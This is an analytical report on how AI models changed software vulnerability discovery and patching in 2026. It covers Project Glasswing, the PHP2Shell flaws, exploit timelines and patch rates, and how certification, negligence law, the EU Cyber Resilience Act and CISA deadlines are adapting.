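Independent security firms did most of the checking in May, which confirmed 90.6 per cent of the serious candidates as real. Maintainers apply a stricter test, also asking whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether the behaviour breaks a promise the project makes, and whether they have already fixed the flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had received 45 reports through Glasswing by November. VulnCheck could examine 34 of them, nine of which he had yet to judge. Of the other 25, he had confirmed six, about a quarter, as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejected 19.

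In the cost model from Pesoli and colleagues, each real finding costs more when a smaller share of reports is confirmed. If Stenberg needed an hour per report, he spent about four hours reviewing reports for each confirmed flaw before starting the repair. Claude's severity ratings add to the work because maintainers can't rely on them to decide what to fix first. Where the ledger gave both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 per cent.

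Companies can patch their own code much faster than open-source maintainers can. Anthropic reports that Claude Security, its scanning tool for businesses, helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched under Glasswing by then. It attributes the difference to businesses being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June, promised that Anthropic would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the fixes. In October, Anthropic released a scanner that open-source maintainers can ask to use, but they have to judge the results themselves.

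### The PHP flaws

The two flaws Calif found in the core of PHP, which researchers named PHP2Shell, were also repaired slowly, but far more was at stake. In the first, PHP runs out of memory halfway through a web request, jumps straight to its clean-up code and leaves half-built data behind. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that the clean-up code treats this data as complete, so an attacker who controls the leftover bytes can run commands on the server. In the second, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory it has already released, and a later request may use it.

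PHP's developers had seen signs of the first flaw in 2024, while fixing problems from an outside audit. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026) reports that they gave priority to clearer problems because nobody had worked out an attack. Each possible repair also had drawbacks. Some could have broken existing programs or let attackers crash servers, and others required changes to extensions that outsiders maintained. The team wanted a consensus but couldn't reach one. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, later called this a structural failure.

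Postponing the repair was easier to defend in 2024 than it looks now. Someone had already found the flaw, but the effort needed to build an exploit (*X*) seemed too great for anyone to try. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, put the necessary steps at the limit of what human experts could practically achieve. The models mainly lowered *X*, and the flaw was still there when they did.

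Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researcher Ryan Austin found several attack methods on 1 August, reported the first flaw on 11 August and sent a working demonstration three days later, according to OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also reported the underlying fault on 11 August, and Wiz reported its findings on 24 August.

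The repair took 71 days from Calif's first report, even though it was the PHP team's highest priority. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which coordinated the response, attributed the length of the repair to major changes in PHP's engine. AI tools helped the team check reports and reproduce attacks, but people made every decision and worked on every patch. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Since July, its security team had also published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

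The team had planned the release for 22 October, but brought it forward to the 21st after the flaws' identifiers began to circulate on the 20th. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack. On the morning of the 21st, the software company Chainguard released packages containing the fix more than six hours before everyone else could get it. Attackers could therefore study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

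### How independent the discoveries were

Wiz used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the flaws, although it gave Gemini most of the credit, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). Calif and OpenAI were partners in the same programme, and both used OpenAI's models. Calif and Wiz are nevertheless often said to have used different companies' models. Sundararajan's *Black October*, for example, says Wiz used in-house models. These discoveries are good evidence that several teams can reach one flaw within weeks, but weaker evidence that unrelated models lead to it.

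The teams may also have had similar reasons to look there. *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, a UA.News summary of a TIME article, describes how Wiz asked an agent to try a known WordPress weakness on Drupal, another system for building websites. Eight hours later, the agent reported that the attack had failed but that it had noticed a problem in PHP. UA.News dates this to early August, but Wiz's timeline gives 19 August. A month earlier, Searchlight Cyber had published a serious flaw in WordPress that it had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Ozment noticed a similar rush to a new target, image-processing software, in 2004.

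At Calif, too, a person rather than the model decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004, according to security consultant Daniel Card in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

Shared tools can increase the overlap. Two people who independently give the same model the same code will often get the same suspected flaws. This helps defenders who repair promptly, because they remove the flaws attackers would have found, but defenders who wait leave those flaws open to attack.

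Suppose that attackers would rediscover a share *r* of known flaws within a year, at a steady rate. The chance that they find a particular flaw before its repair, *T* years later, is

*1 − (1 − r)^T*

The table uses three rates: RAND's, the upper estimate from the 2017 study of public records, and an invented rate for attackers who share the defenders' tools.

| Time until repair | 5.7% a year | 20% a year | 50% a month (invented) |
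|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.1% | 0.4% | 15% |
| 71 days, as for PHP | 1% | 4% | 80% |
| Two years | 11% | 36% | Nearly 100% |

At RAND's rate, a defender could take 71 days to repair a flaw and still almost always finish before anyone else found it, but 94 out of 100 repairs would remove flaws that nobody else was going to find that year. At the invented rate, almost every repair would remove a flaw before attackers found it, as long as the repair arrived within days. The calculation overstates the danger because it treats everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker. In the PHP case, all three known finders reported what they had found.

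Attackers may also have found the PHP flaws on their own. Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026) reports that on 17 October, before the identifiers leaked, Amazon recorded attempts to use the flaws against its honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attacks. Amazon doesn't know how the attackers had learned about the flaws. By then many people were working on the repair, and Linux distributors received it ahead of the public, so a leak is at least as likely as an independent discovery.

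The Glasswing ledger may contain broader evidence of rediscovery. Duplicates rose from two in September to 1,654 in November, more than a fifth of the public findings. Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, and 18 of the September findings had been patched before Anthropic reported them. But a duplicate can also be two reports of one flaw from Anthropic's own scans, and a batch update can hide whether the overlap built up over weeks or years. The figure therefore can't be compared with the yearly rates from 2017.

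### How quickly attacks follow

Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, estimates that people used to take a month or two to publish a working demonstration of a flaw, and criminals took another month or two to add it to their tools. He told AFP that both steps now take hours or days (Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026). Half of all flaws in Lohn and Jackson's older records had an exploit within 50 days, which roughly fits the slower pace he remembers.

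July's WordPress flaw fits the faster one. The developers released repairs on 17 July, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) describes attackers using the flaw to install hidden control programs on servers. The full attack worked only on versions released since December 2025, so the flaw came from code added in the previous eight months and had not been overlooked for decades.

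For PHP, the answer depends on what counts as an attack. The times for 20 and 21 October come from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws partly on the company's own traffic data.

| Event | Time relative to the planned release of the fix |
|---|---|
| Amazon's honeypots record attempts | 4 days before |
| The flaws' identifiers circulate | 23 hours before |
| Calif publishes its video | 18 hours before |
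| Fastly sees the first tool named after the flaws | 10 hours before |
| Chainguard publishes packages with the fix | 6 hours before |
| News of a successful attack on a honeypot | 5 days after |
| Attacks on Check Point's security gateways begin | 9 days after |

The same flaw could therefore be recorded as minus four days or plus nine. Many early attempts probably could not have worked. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* mentions that non-working exploits circulated before the fix. About a third of the traffic that Fastly stored came from tools that identified themselves as defensive checks.

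A single average time to exploit can be misleading. If attackers first exploit nine flaws 10 days after disclosure and a tenth 300 days before it, the average is minus 21 days, even though the typical owner had 10 days to patch. Recent averages also look too short because they can include only attacks that have already happened. A flaw disclosed in October, for example, hasn't been public for 200 days yet, so it can't add a delay that long to the average. Time to exploit has fallen from months to days in well-known cases, but an average below zero doesn't prove that patching has become pointless.

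### How many attacks succeed

Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, or 7.5 a month, up from 6.5 a month in 2024. These figures are a baseline from before Mythos Preview, so they can't show whether Ptacek was right. Such counts are also uncertain, because attempts are easier to see than successes. Amazon saw attempts to exploit PHP2Shell before it was patched but doesn't know whether any worked against a real system.

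Daniel estimates that attackers ever use 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws and sees no sign that this share is rising. Even a steady share would mean more danger if the number of known flaws grew, because attackers would use twice as many if the total doubled. The share should fall if models mainly add minor flaws to the public record. By November, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs that Garrity attributes to Anthropic, or 0.45 per cent.

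Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It also fits a more favourable account of Glasswing, in which defenders repaired the flaws before attackers knew about them. Attackers may also need more time, since most of these CVEs are only months old and attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw on machines that haven't installed it.

The telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches appears to favour Ptacek. It covers about 22,000 confirmed breaches, and exploited flaws were the most common way in, according to ThreatCluster's *Project Glasswing expands amid rising vulnerability threats* (2026). But Elze had included old, unpatched flaws among the cheap ways in, so the ranking alone doesn't separate his account from Ptacek's. Verizon had also published the report by the start of June, too early to reveal much about the models of 2026.

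Attempted attacks rose sharply after the PHP release. Cloudflare's chief executive spoke of tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes and later of millions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. But about three weeks after the release, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Attacking a real server is harder than attacking a demonstration system, partly because the attacker has to know exactly which build of PHP the server runs.

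Better detection explains part of the contrast. Companies such as Cloudflare, Fastly and Amazon monitor a great deal of internet traffic and were looking for this flaw, so they recorded attempts that would once have gone unnoticed. Successful break-ins are harder to detect, and some may be discovered later. Reports can also overstate how often attackers succeeded in using the flaw. On 25 October, Palo Alto Networks' research team withdrew its claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government body, because it could not confirm how they had got in.

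By mid-November the confirmed damage was more serious. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell to break into a network connected to the US government, and that the security firm Dream had found dozens of compromised firewalls. In some attacks on Check Point's gateways, intruders installed tools for destroying virtual servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The damage was well short of the mass break-in that some experts had expected, but it occurred even though everyone who found the flaws was on the defenders' side.

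### Who gets a repair

Four weeks after the release, more than half of the 50 million exposed servers still lacked the PHP fix, according to Cybernews, citing the scanning company Censys. That may be faster than usual, since in Lohn and Jackson's data half of the machines affected by a typical flaw were still unpatched after 100 days. Censys may also have counted some repaired servers as unpatched, because Linux distributors often add a fix without changing the version number that scanners check.

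Large companies had ways to protect themselves before they patched. Cloudflare blocked known forms of the attack for all its customers, including non-paying ones, about nine hours before the public announcement. This made attacks harder without changing the flawed code. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution. Switching a system off protects it very effectively for a few hours, but a hospital or a small shop can't do that every month.

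Big software vendors are also releasing more patches. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Customers still have to install the patches. Daniel says most businesses used to test every patch at length to avoid breaking anything, and he suggests comparing that risk with the cost of an attack. To use invented figures, a 1 per cent chance that a patch causes a $1 million outage costs $10,000 on average. If an attack would cost $50 million, waiting is worse once it raises the chance of an attack by more than 0.02 percentage points.

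Smaller projects rely on a few people. One widely used source of PHP packages had no updates on the day of the release because volunteers maintain it, and Help Net Security relayed advice to get PHP elsewhere. The PHP team also published minimal repairs for the unsupported versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but administrators had to build them from source or wait for a distributor to build them.

Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* cites an estimate that more than 800,000 internet hosts run versions of PHP so old that they will never get a fix. It also reports that 27 per cent of PHP sites use version 7 and 7.7 per cent use version 5. Tom's Hardware puts the share of installations past the end of support much higher, at 73 per cent, perhaps because it includes later unsupported versions or counts installations instead of websites. Neither outlet's figures cover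 all the devices that contain PHP without their owners knowing it. The forensics expert Hal Pomeranz expects that many of these devices will never receive a patch.

These are close to the systems Ptacek had in mind, and a model that builds exploits makes them easier to attack every year without making them easier to repair. The confirmed attacks on firewalls also fit Elze's account, because those on Palo Alto's devices reached administration pages that owners had left open to the internet. An owner who closes such a page to the internet protects the device even if its maker never repairs it.

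PHP's developers had not finished their own repairs either. On 23 October, PHP's *News Archive* (2026) described a further flaw and recommended switching off one feature until the next regular release. That release, on 19 November, fixed 18 flaws, seven of them critical, although all required unusual settings. Depthfirst had found one of the critical flaws with AI models. Administrators who had not yet installed October's fix now had two updates to install.

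## How engineering practice, certification and law are redefining "enough"

By autumn 2026 nobody had settled whether the balance had broken, but developers still had to decide when a product was ready to sell, and officials had to decide how many days to give owners to patch a flaw.

### Four engineering responses

Developers can scan their own code before release, update users' machines faster, remove or isolate exposed parts, or eliminate whole classes of flaw. These responses change different terms of the cost inequality. The table applies them to the hypothetical attack described earlier, on a target worth $50,000. Discovery costs $1,000, the exploit $20,000 and everything else $10,000, so the attacker gains $19,000 if the owner does nothing.

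| Response | Main term it changes | Effect on the invented attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning code before release | Discovery cost, *D* | Deters it if the next flaw costs more than $20,000 to find |
| Faster automatic updates | Total value the attacker can collect, *V* | Limits the number of victims, but the first theft still pays |
| Adding a second, equally strong layer | *D* and exploit cost, *X* | Raises the total cost to $52,000, so a single attack loses $2,000 |
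| Eliminating a class with 70% of the flaws | *D*, and sometimes *X* | Raises discovery to about $3,300, which is not enough alone |

Scanning removes the flaws that are cheapest to find. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) advises security teams to start immediately by asking an AI agent to review any code they have. But if Ross Anderson's *K/t* rule holds, the cost of finding the next flaw grows only in proportion to the testing already done. To raise it from $1,000 to $20,000, the maker would need to do 20 times as much testing, with tools as good as the attacker's. A more realistic aim is code "without any easily findable vulnerabilities", as Schneier on Security puts it, though what counts as easy changes with every new model.

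Scanning code with AI models has its own risks and costs. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a team may leak its code to the company hosting the model, or give the model too much access to working systems. One reader of Schneier's essay wrote that his team's compiler costs $100,000 per licence, so they can't let machines build and test the program at will.

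Automatic updates do more to deter attacks on published flaws than on secret ones. In the example, a thief who spends $21,000 on an exploit for a secret flaw makes $40,000 from his first victim, after running costs and risk. He is $19,000 ahead even if every other machine is fixed a minute later. Once a flaw is public and he has a working exploit, a random attempt earns him, on average, $50,000 times the share of machines still unpatched, less $10,000. He loses money when fewer than one machine in five is unpatched, unless he can tell in advance which ones. Fast updates also spread mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

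Removing exposed code or systems helps even if nobody knows where the flaws are. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Linux developers have begun deleting code from the kernel because they worry about what language models will find in it. The Alliance's *Core Collapse* defines coverage density as defensive resources, such as staff, divided by the number of systems and other assets to defend. A company that switches off a third of its systems can therefore devote 50 per cent more resources to each of the rest. An extra layer of defence is weaker protection against a thief who can reuse his work, and in the example he would make a profit from his second victim.

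In the long term, the NCSC mainly hopes to eliminate whole classes of flaw. Its 2026 annual review argues that people can't find and manually patch every flaw as fast as machines discover them, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has urged vendors to adopt memory safety and containment. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70 per cent of serious flaws in some of their large products to memory errors. Removing those errors does little to *D* if the remaining 30 per cent are just as easy to find. The bigger gain is in *X*, because memory errors often let an attacker run his own code.

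Google's Android team has shown that adopting memory-safe languages can work without rewriting most of the old code. It wrote much of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and Google reported in November 2025 that memory errors made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76 per cent in 2019. The team reasoned that new code contains most of the flaws, and that old code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws. That reasoning is weaker now that models find flaws that people and fuzzers missed for 20 years.

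### What a proof covers

Formal verification is the most ambitious way to eliminate classes of flaw. Its best-known success is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification says. The proof rules out several kinds of flaw in that code, including writing past the end of a buffer and using an invalid memory address. Later proofs showed that, in a suitably configured system, the kernel stops one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled kernel matches its C code, so users need not trust the compiler.

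These proofs assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes, and the original proof also assumed that the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct. The confidentiality result does not cover secrets that leak through timing, which is how the speculative processor flaws in Böhme's example work. The specification may also permit something its writers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. A proof about the kernel does not cover the applications running on it, so a banking program on seL4 can still show one customer another's statement, although a break-in to that program need not spread to the rest of the machine.

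The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing tools and methods, for roughly 8,700 lines of C. At 220 working days a year, that is about two lines a day, the low end of what specialists managed on an early project in the Orange Book period. Klein and colleagues thought a similar kernel would take them about six person-years, or six to seven lines a day. At two lines a day, a proof for FFmpeg's 1.5 million lines would take about 3,400 person-years. depthfirst searched that code for flaws with about $1,000 of computing.

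Language models could change this ratio more than they change most security work, because a small, trusted program can check a proof automatically and with very little effort. A model can therefore produce a thousand wrong proofs and waste only computing time, whereas a maintainer could spend weeks on a thousand wrong flaw reports. People still have to check that the model has proved the right statement and has not weakened it or assumed the hard part.

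On VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of small programming tasks from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, the best general-purpose model proved fewer than one program in twenty correct on a single try. Models have had more than a year to improve since then, so the figure is not a current limit. It also shows little about a large program that changes every day, because its proof needs repair after each change. If models learn to make those repairs cheaply, the old objection from the VAX kernel, that verified products are out of date when they reach the market, would be much weaker. People would still be responsible for the specification, and nobody has written a complete one for a web browser.

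### How Common Criteria scores an attacker

Certification has to express how hard a product is to attack as a number. Evaluators who use the Common Criteria, which succeeded the Orange Book, look for possible attacks and give each one points for the time, expertise, equipment, product knowledge and product access it requires. An attack that scores 9 points or fewer needs only basic ability, and a product open to it fails the vulnerability test. If the easiest attack scores 10 to 13, the product resists attackers with *basic* potential. The next levels of resistance are *enhanced-basic* (14 to 19), *moderate* (20 to 24) and *high* (25 or more).

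In a hypothetical example, an expert could break into a network gateway after almost three months of work, using only public information and ordinary equipment, but would have to reach the device from inside the customer's network. The standard's evaluation manual sets the points for each of these factors.

| Factor | Expert without a model | Less skilled person with a public model | The same person with a restricted model |
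|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to three months: 10 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Attackers the product resists | Moderate | None | Basic |

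The gateway loses 12 points and its rating, although nobody has changed its code. The last column counts a model as specialised equipment if only selected organisations can use it, which an evaluator might dispute. On that reading, the product's score falls twice, first when the model is built and again when the public can use it. The second drop may come quickly. iTnews reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency has warned that it is no longer safe to assume attackers will lag many months behind the best models.

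A model does not reduce the points given for access or special equipment, so a product that an attacker has to open in a laboratory keeps more of its score than one he can reach over a network. Secret design documents are worth up to 11 points, but only if the attack needs them. If a model can work out the same facts from the compiled program, the evaluator should remove those points too.

The certificate issued before the model's release doesn't change by itself. It records how well one version of the product resisted the attacks that evaluators could foresee at the time. Under the EU's version of the scheme, a certificate lasts at most five years. Its holder must watch for new flaws, and the certifier can withdraw it if the holder doesn't deal with them. But this process starts most naturally with a particular flaw. If attacks become easier in general, nobody receives a report they have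 to answer, so the gateway could keep its *moderate* rating until someone requests a reassessment or an attacker breaks in.

Some authorities have started to certify how an organisation responds, not only how a product scored on one day. In a notice of 16 June, FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, said that monthly scans are insufficient, though most of its older-style certified services rely on them. From 7 December, providers must continually evaluate whether a flaw is reachable and exploitable, and assume that attackers can automate its exploitation unless they have evidence otherwise. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that still isn't following the rules after 7 March 2027. The NCSC is moving the same way with Principles Based Assurance, which techUK describes as a shift from one-off checks to evidence that is updated as threats change.

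A certificate of this kind shows customers only that the provider will probably notice an attack and respond, not how hard the attack would be. A provider can follow every rule for handling flaws and still run software that a good AI model can break in an afternoon.

### When skipping a scan becomes negligent

American courts have a well-known formula for reasonable care. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand heard a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. He wrote that the owner's duty depends on the burden of a precaution *B*, the probability of harm *P* and the size of the loss *L*. An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if

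*B < PL*

For a scan, *P* should be how much the scan reduces the probability of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that scanning a product before release lowers the chance of a serious breach by one percentage point, and that a breach would cost those affected $2 million in total. *PL* is then $20,000. A maker could reasonably skip the search if it meant paying experts $100,000, but skipping it looks negligent if it costs $1,000.

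But the maker's burden also includes checking the scan's reports and repairing the flaws it finds. If the scan costs $1,000, its 50 reports each take an hour to check at $150 an hour, and five real flaws cost $2,000 each to repair, *B* is $18,500, just below the *PL* of $20,000. A free scan would lower *B* by only $1,000. Cheaper scanning raises the duty until checking and repair make up most of the burden. After that, the duty rises mainly because attackers have the same tools. If attackers' use of them means that the scan prevents three percentage points of risk instead of one, *PL* rises to $60,000.

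The *L* in this test includes other people's losses, which the firm in the Gordon–Loeb model ignores, so a court that applied the test well would correct part of the incentive problem Ross Anderson described. A maker also couldn't defend itself by pointing out that nobody else scans. In a 1932 case, Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but reliable sets were cheap, and Hand wrote that a whole industry might lag in adopting a new device.

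A claimant also has to show that the missing scan would have prevented the harm, which is harder with language models than with radios. If a model finds the flaw in one run out of 100 on average, roughly as in Heelan's larger test, a single run will almost certainly miss it, and 100 runs have a 63 per cent chance of finding it. A court would therefore have to decide how many runs a careful company would pay for.

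Most of this remains theoretical for software makers in the United States, because licences usually disclaim liability and negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses. The test matters more for organisations that hold other people's data, such as the hotel company Wyndham. The British government plans to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to techUK. Schneier thinks licences would also have to change for customers to patch software themselves, because vendors now control when a patch appears.

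### Is a findable flaw a known flaw?

The EU has written the "secure enough" standard into law for almost everything with software in it. The European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which set out the main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, require makers to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch* (2026) explains that makers don't have to remove every vulnerability.

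Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. But the duty to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting began on 11 September 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It covers products that were already on sale, and makers have 24 hours to send a first warning. A firewall maker that learned in October of attacks on its devices through the PHP flaws therefore had a day to tell the authorities.

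The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions, but it doesn't define "known". On the ordinary meaning of the word, a flaw in a new doorbell camera is not known if a $1,000 scan would reveal it but the maker never runs one. Counting that flaw as known would turn the rule into a ban on every discoverable flaw, which would get stricter with each new AI model and fit badly with a law based on risk.

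Under the ordinary reading, a maker seems to benefit from not looking for flaws, but other duties in the Act limit that benefit. The maker has to assess the product's risks, test its security regularly, handle flaws throughout a support period and give outsiders a contact point for reporting them. Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* notes that a manufacturer can learn of a flaw through such duties. If an outsider runs the $1,000 scan and sends the maker the result, the flaw is known from then on. Until then, the maker of the doorbell camera is probably breaking the duty to test rather than the ban on known flaws. A regulator can prove a breach of the ban with one email, but to prove a breach of the duty to test, it has to argue about what testing was adequate.

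A maker that scans its software and ignores the output is in a more awkward position. Suppose it has 500 unchecked reports from a model, of which perhaps ten are real. It doesn't know which ten, but the Act requires makers to correct a product when they "know or have reason to believe" that it doesn't conform, and a regulator could argue that the unchecked reports are such a reason. Cheap discovery may therefore create a legal burden as soon as somebody generates the reports.

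Makers can also dispute whether a flaw is exploitable. According to Sorena AI's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, the European Commission says in its published answers that this depends on the case and on protections already in the product, so a flaw behind a strong sandbox may not count. This brings *X* into the law with the same weakness as in certification, because a model that gets through the sandbox can turn an acceptable flaw into a forbidden one. The ban applies when the maker places the product on the market. If a better model exposes a flaw a month later, the maker must deal with it but has not broken the ban.

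The Commission published longer guidance on 27 July 2026. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission publishes implementation guidance* (2026) lists four contested questions the guidance addresses: scope and open-source software, substantial modification, support periods, and the overlap with other EU laws. The meaning of "known" is not among them. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "known" means.

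Another EU law comes closer to holding makers liable for findable flaws. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, into national law. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the maker was careless. A maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but it would struggle to show this for a flaw that a $1,000 scan reveals. However, most data theft causes none of the harms the directive covers.

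### Three days to patch

Governments changed their advice on patching within weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that on 1 May Whitehouse told British organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". He expected AI to force them to make years of neglected repairs in quick succession. He advised them to begin with internet-facing systems, switch on automatic updates and replace technology that no longer receives fixes. The NCSC had already advised updating internet-facing systems within five days, and operating systems and applications within a week, according to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*.

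The US agency CISA went further, because it can give orders to other federal agencies. Its directive of 10 June replaced deadlines that had averaged two to three weeks. One reason CISA (2026) gave was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. An agency now asks four yes-or-no questions about each flaw: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, whether they would gain total control, and whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers, rearranged here.

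| Exposed to the public? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if not in the catalogue | Deadline if in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial or total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
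| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

The three-day deadline applies to any flaw with at least three "yes" answers, counting total control as a "yes". At one agency CISA analysed, the deadline applied to 1 per cent of the flaws, and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system update, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). National figures also suggest that few flaws are urgent. Digital Watch reports that more than 40,000 flaws received CVE numbers in 2025, while CISA's catalogue recorded about 400 as newly exploited.

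So the directive officially accepts most known flaws for a while and concentrates on the few that attackers are likely to use. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* instead tells organisations to fix every critical and high-severity flaw on internet-facing systems. That rule is simpler, but it could overwhelm an organisation that relied on models' severity ratings, which are often too high, as maintainers found under Glasswing.

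An agency can sometimes extend its deadline for patching a system by taking the system off the internet, as Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk* explains. For the most dangerous kind of flaw that is not yet in the catalogue, the deadline moves from three days to 60. Tenable, which sells software for managing such exposure, calculates in *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* that removing a system from public exposure can give its owner longer to fix 76.7 per cent of its flaws. Removal does not extend the deadline for an automatable flaw that is already in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control.

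The question about automation may not stay useful for long. Only flaws that attackers can't automate are allowed to wait for the next upgrade. If models learn to automate nearly every attack, almost no flaws will qualify, and ones that could have waited for years will have a 60-day deadline. FedRAMP already comes close to this for cloud services by requiring providers to assume automation.

Agencies must follow the new timelines from 7 December, but CISA was already setting deadlines measured in days. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that an order left agencies two days to act. When a catalogued flaw requires a check for intruders, CISA's guidance recommends starting within two hours. Staff should save the contents of a machine's memory before they patch it, because patching could destroy evidence of a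 break-in.

A three-day deadline is still slower than some attacks, and the first recorded attempts on the PHP flaws came before a public fix was available. For the most urgent flaws, the deadline therefore does more to limit how long an intruder can keep coming back than to prevent the first break-in.

### Duties that people can't meet

Many organisations take far longer than these deadlines allow. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 per cent the year before, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Federal News Network that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

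Morey Haber of BeyondTrust made a similar objection before CISA issued the directive, in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. He argued that most organisations don't know at any given moment which of their systems are exposed, and that many scan only once a month. Government agencies had also lost staff and money. BeyondTrust sells security products, so it benefits when customers feel unprepared, but Verizon's figures support his argument. The Cloud Security Alliance uses Wendy Nather's term "Cyber Poverty Line" for the level below which an organisation can't protect itself adequately. A stricter standard doesn't give such an organisation more staff, and may only make the organisation easier to blame after a break-in.

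CISA replies that the directive should save work overall because agencies can postpone so many repairs. That is plausible for an agency with a good list of its systems, which it needs to answer the four questions. An agency without a list would have to make one first, and that may be its largest new task.

A stronger reply is to move the duty to whoever can meet it at the lowest cost. A camera's maker can scan its software once for a million owners, none of whom could do it alone. The Cyber Resilience Act follows this logic by placing most duties on manufacturers. It excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. Small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The Commission's guidance is about 80 pages long and focuses particularly on making compliance easier for smaller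 firms, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

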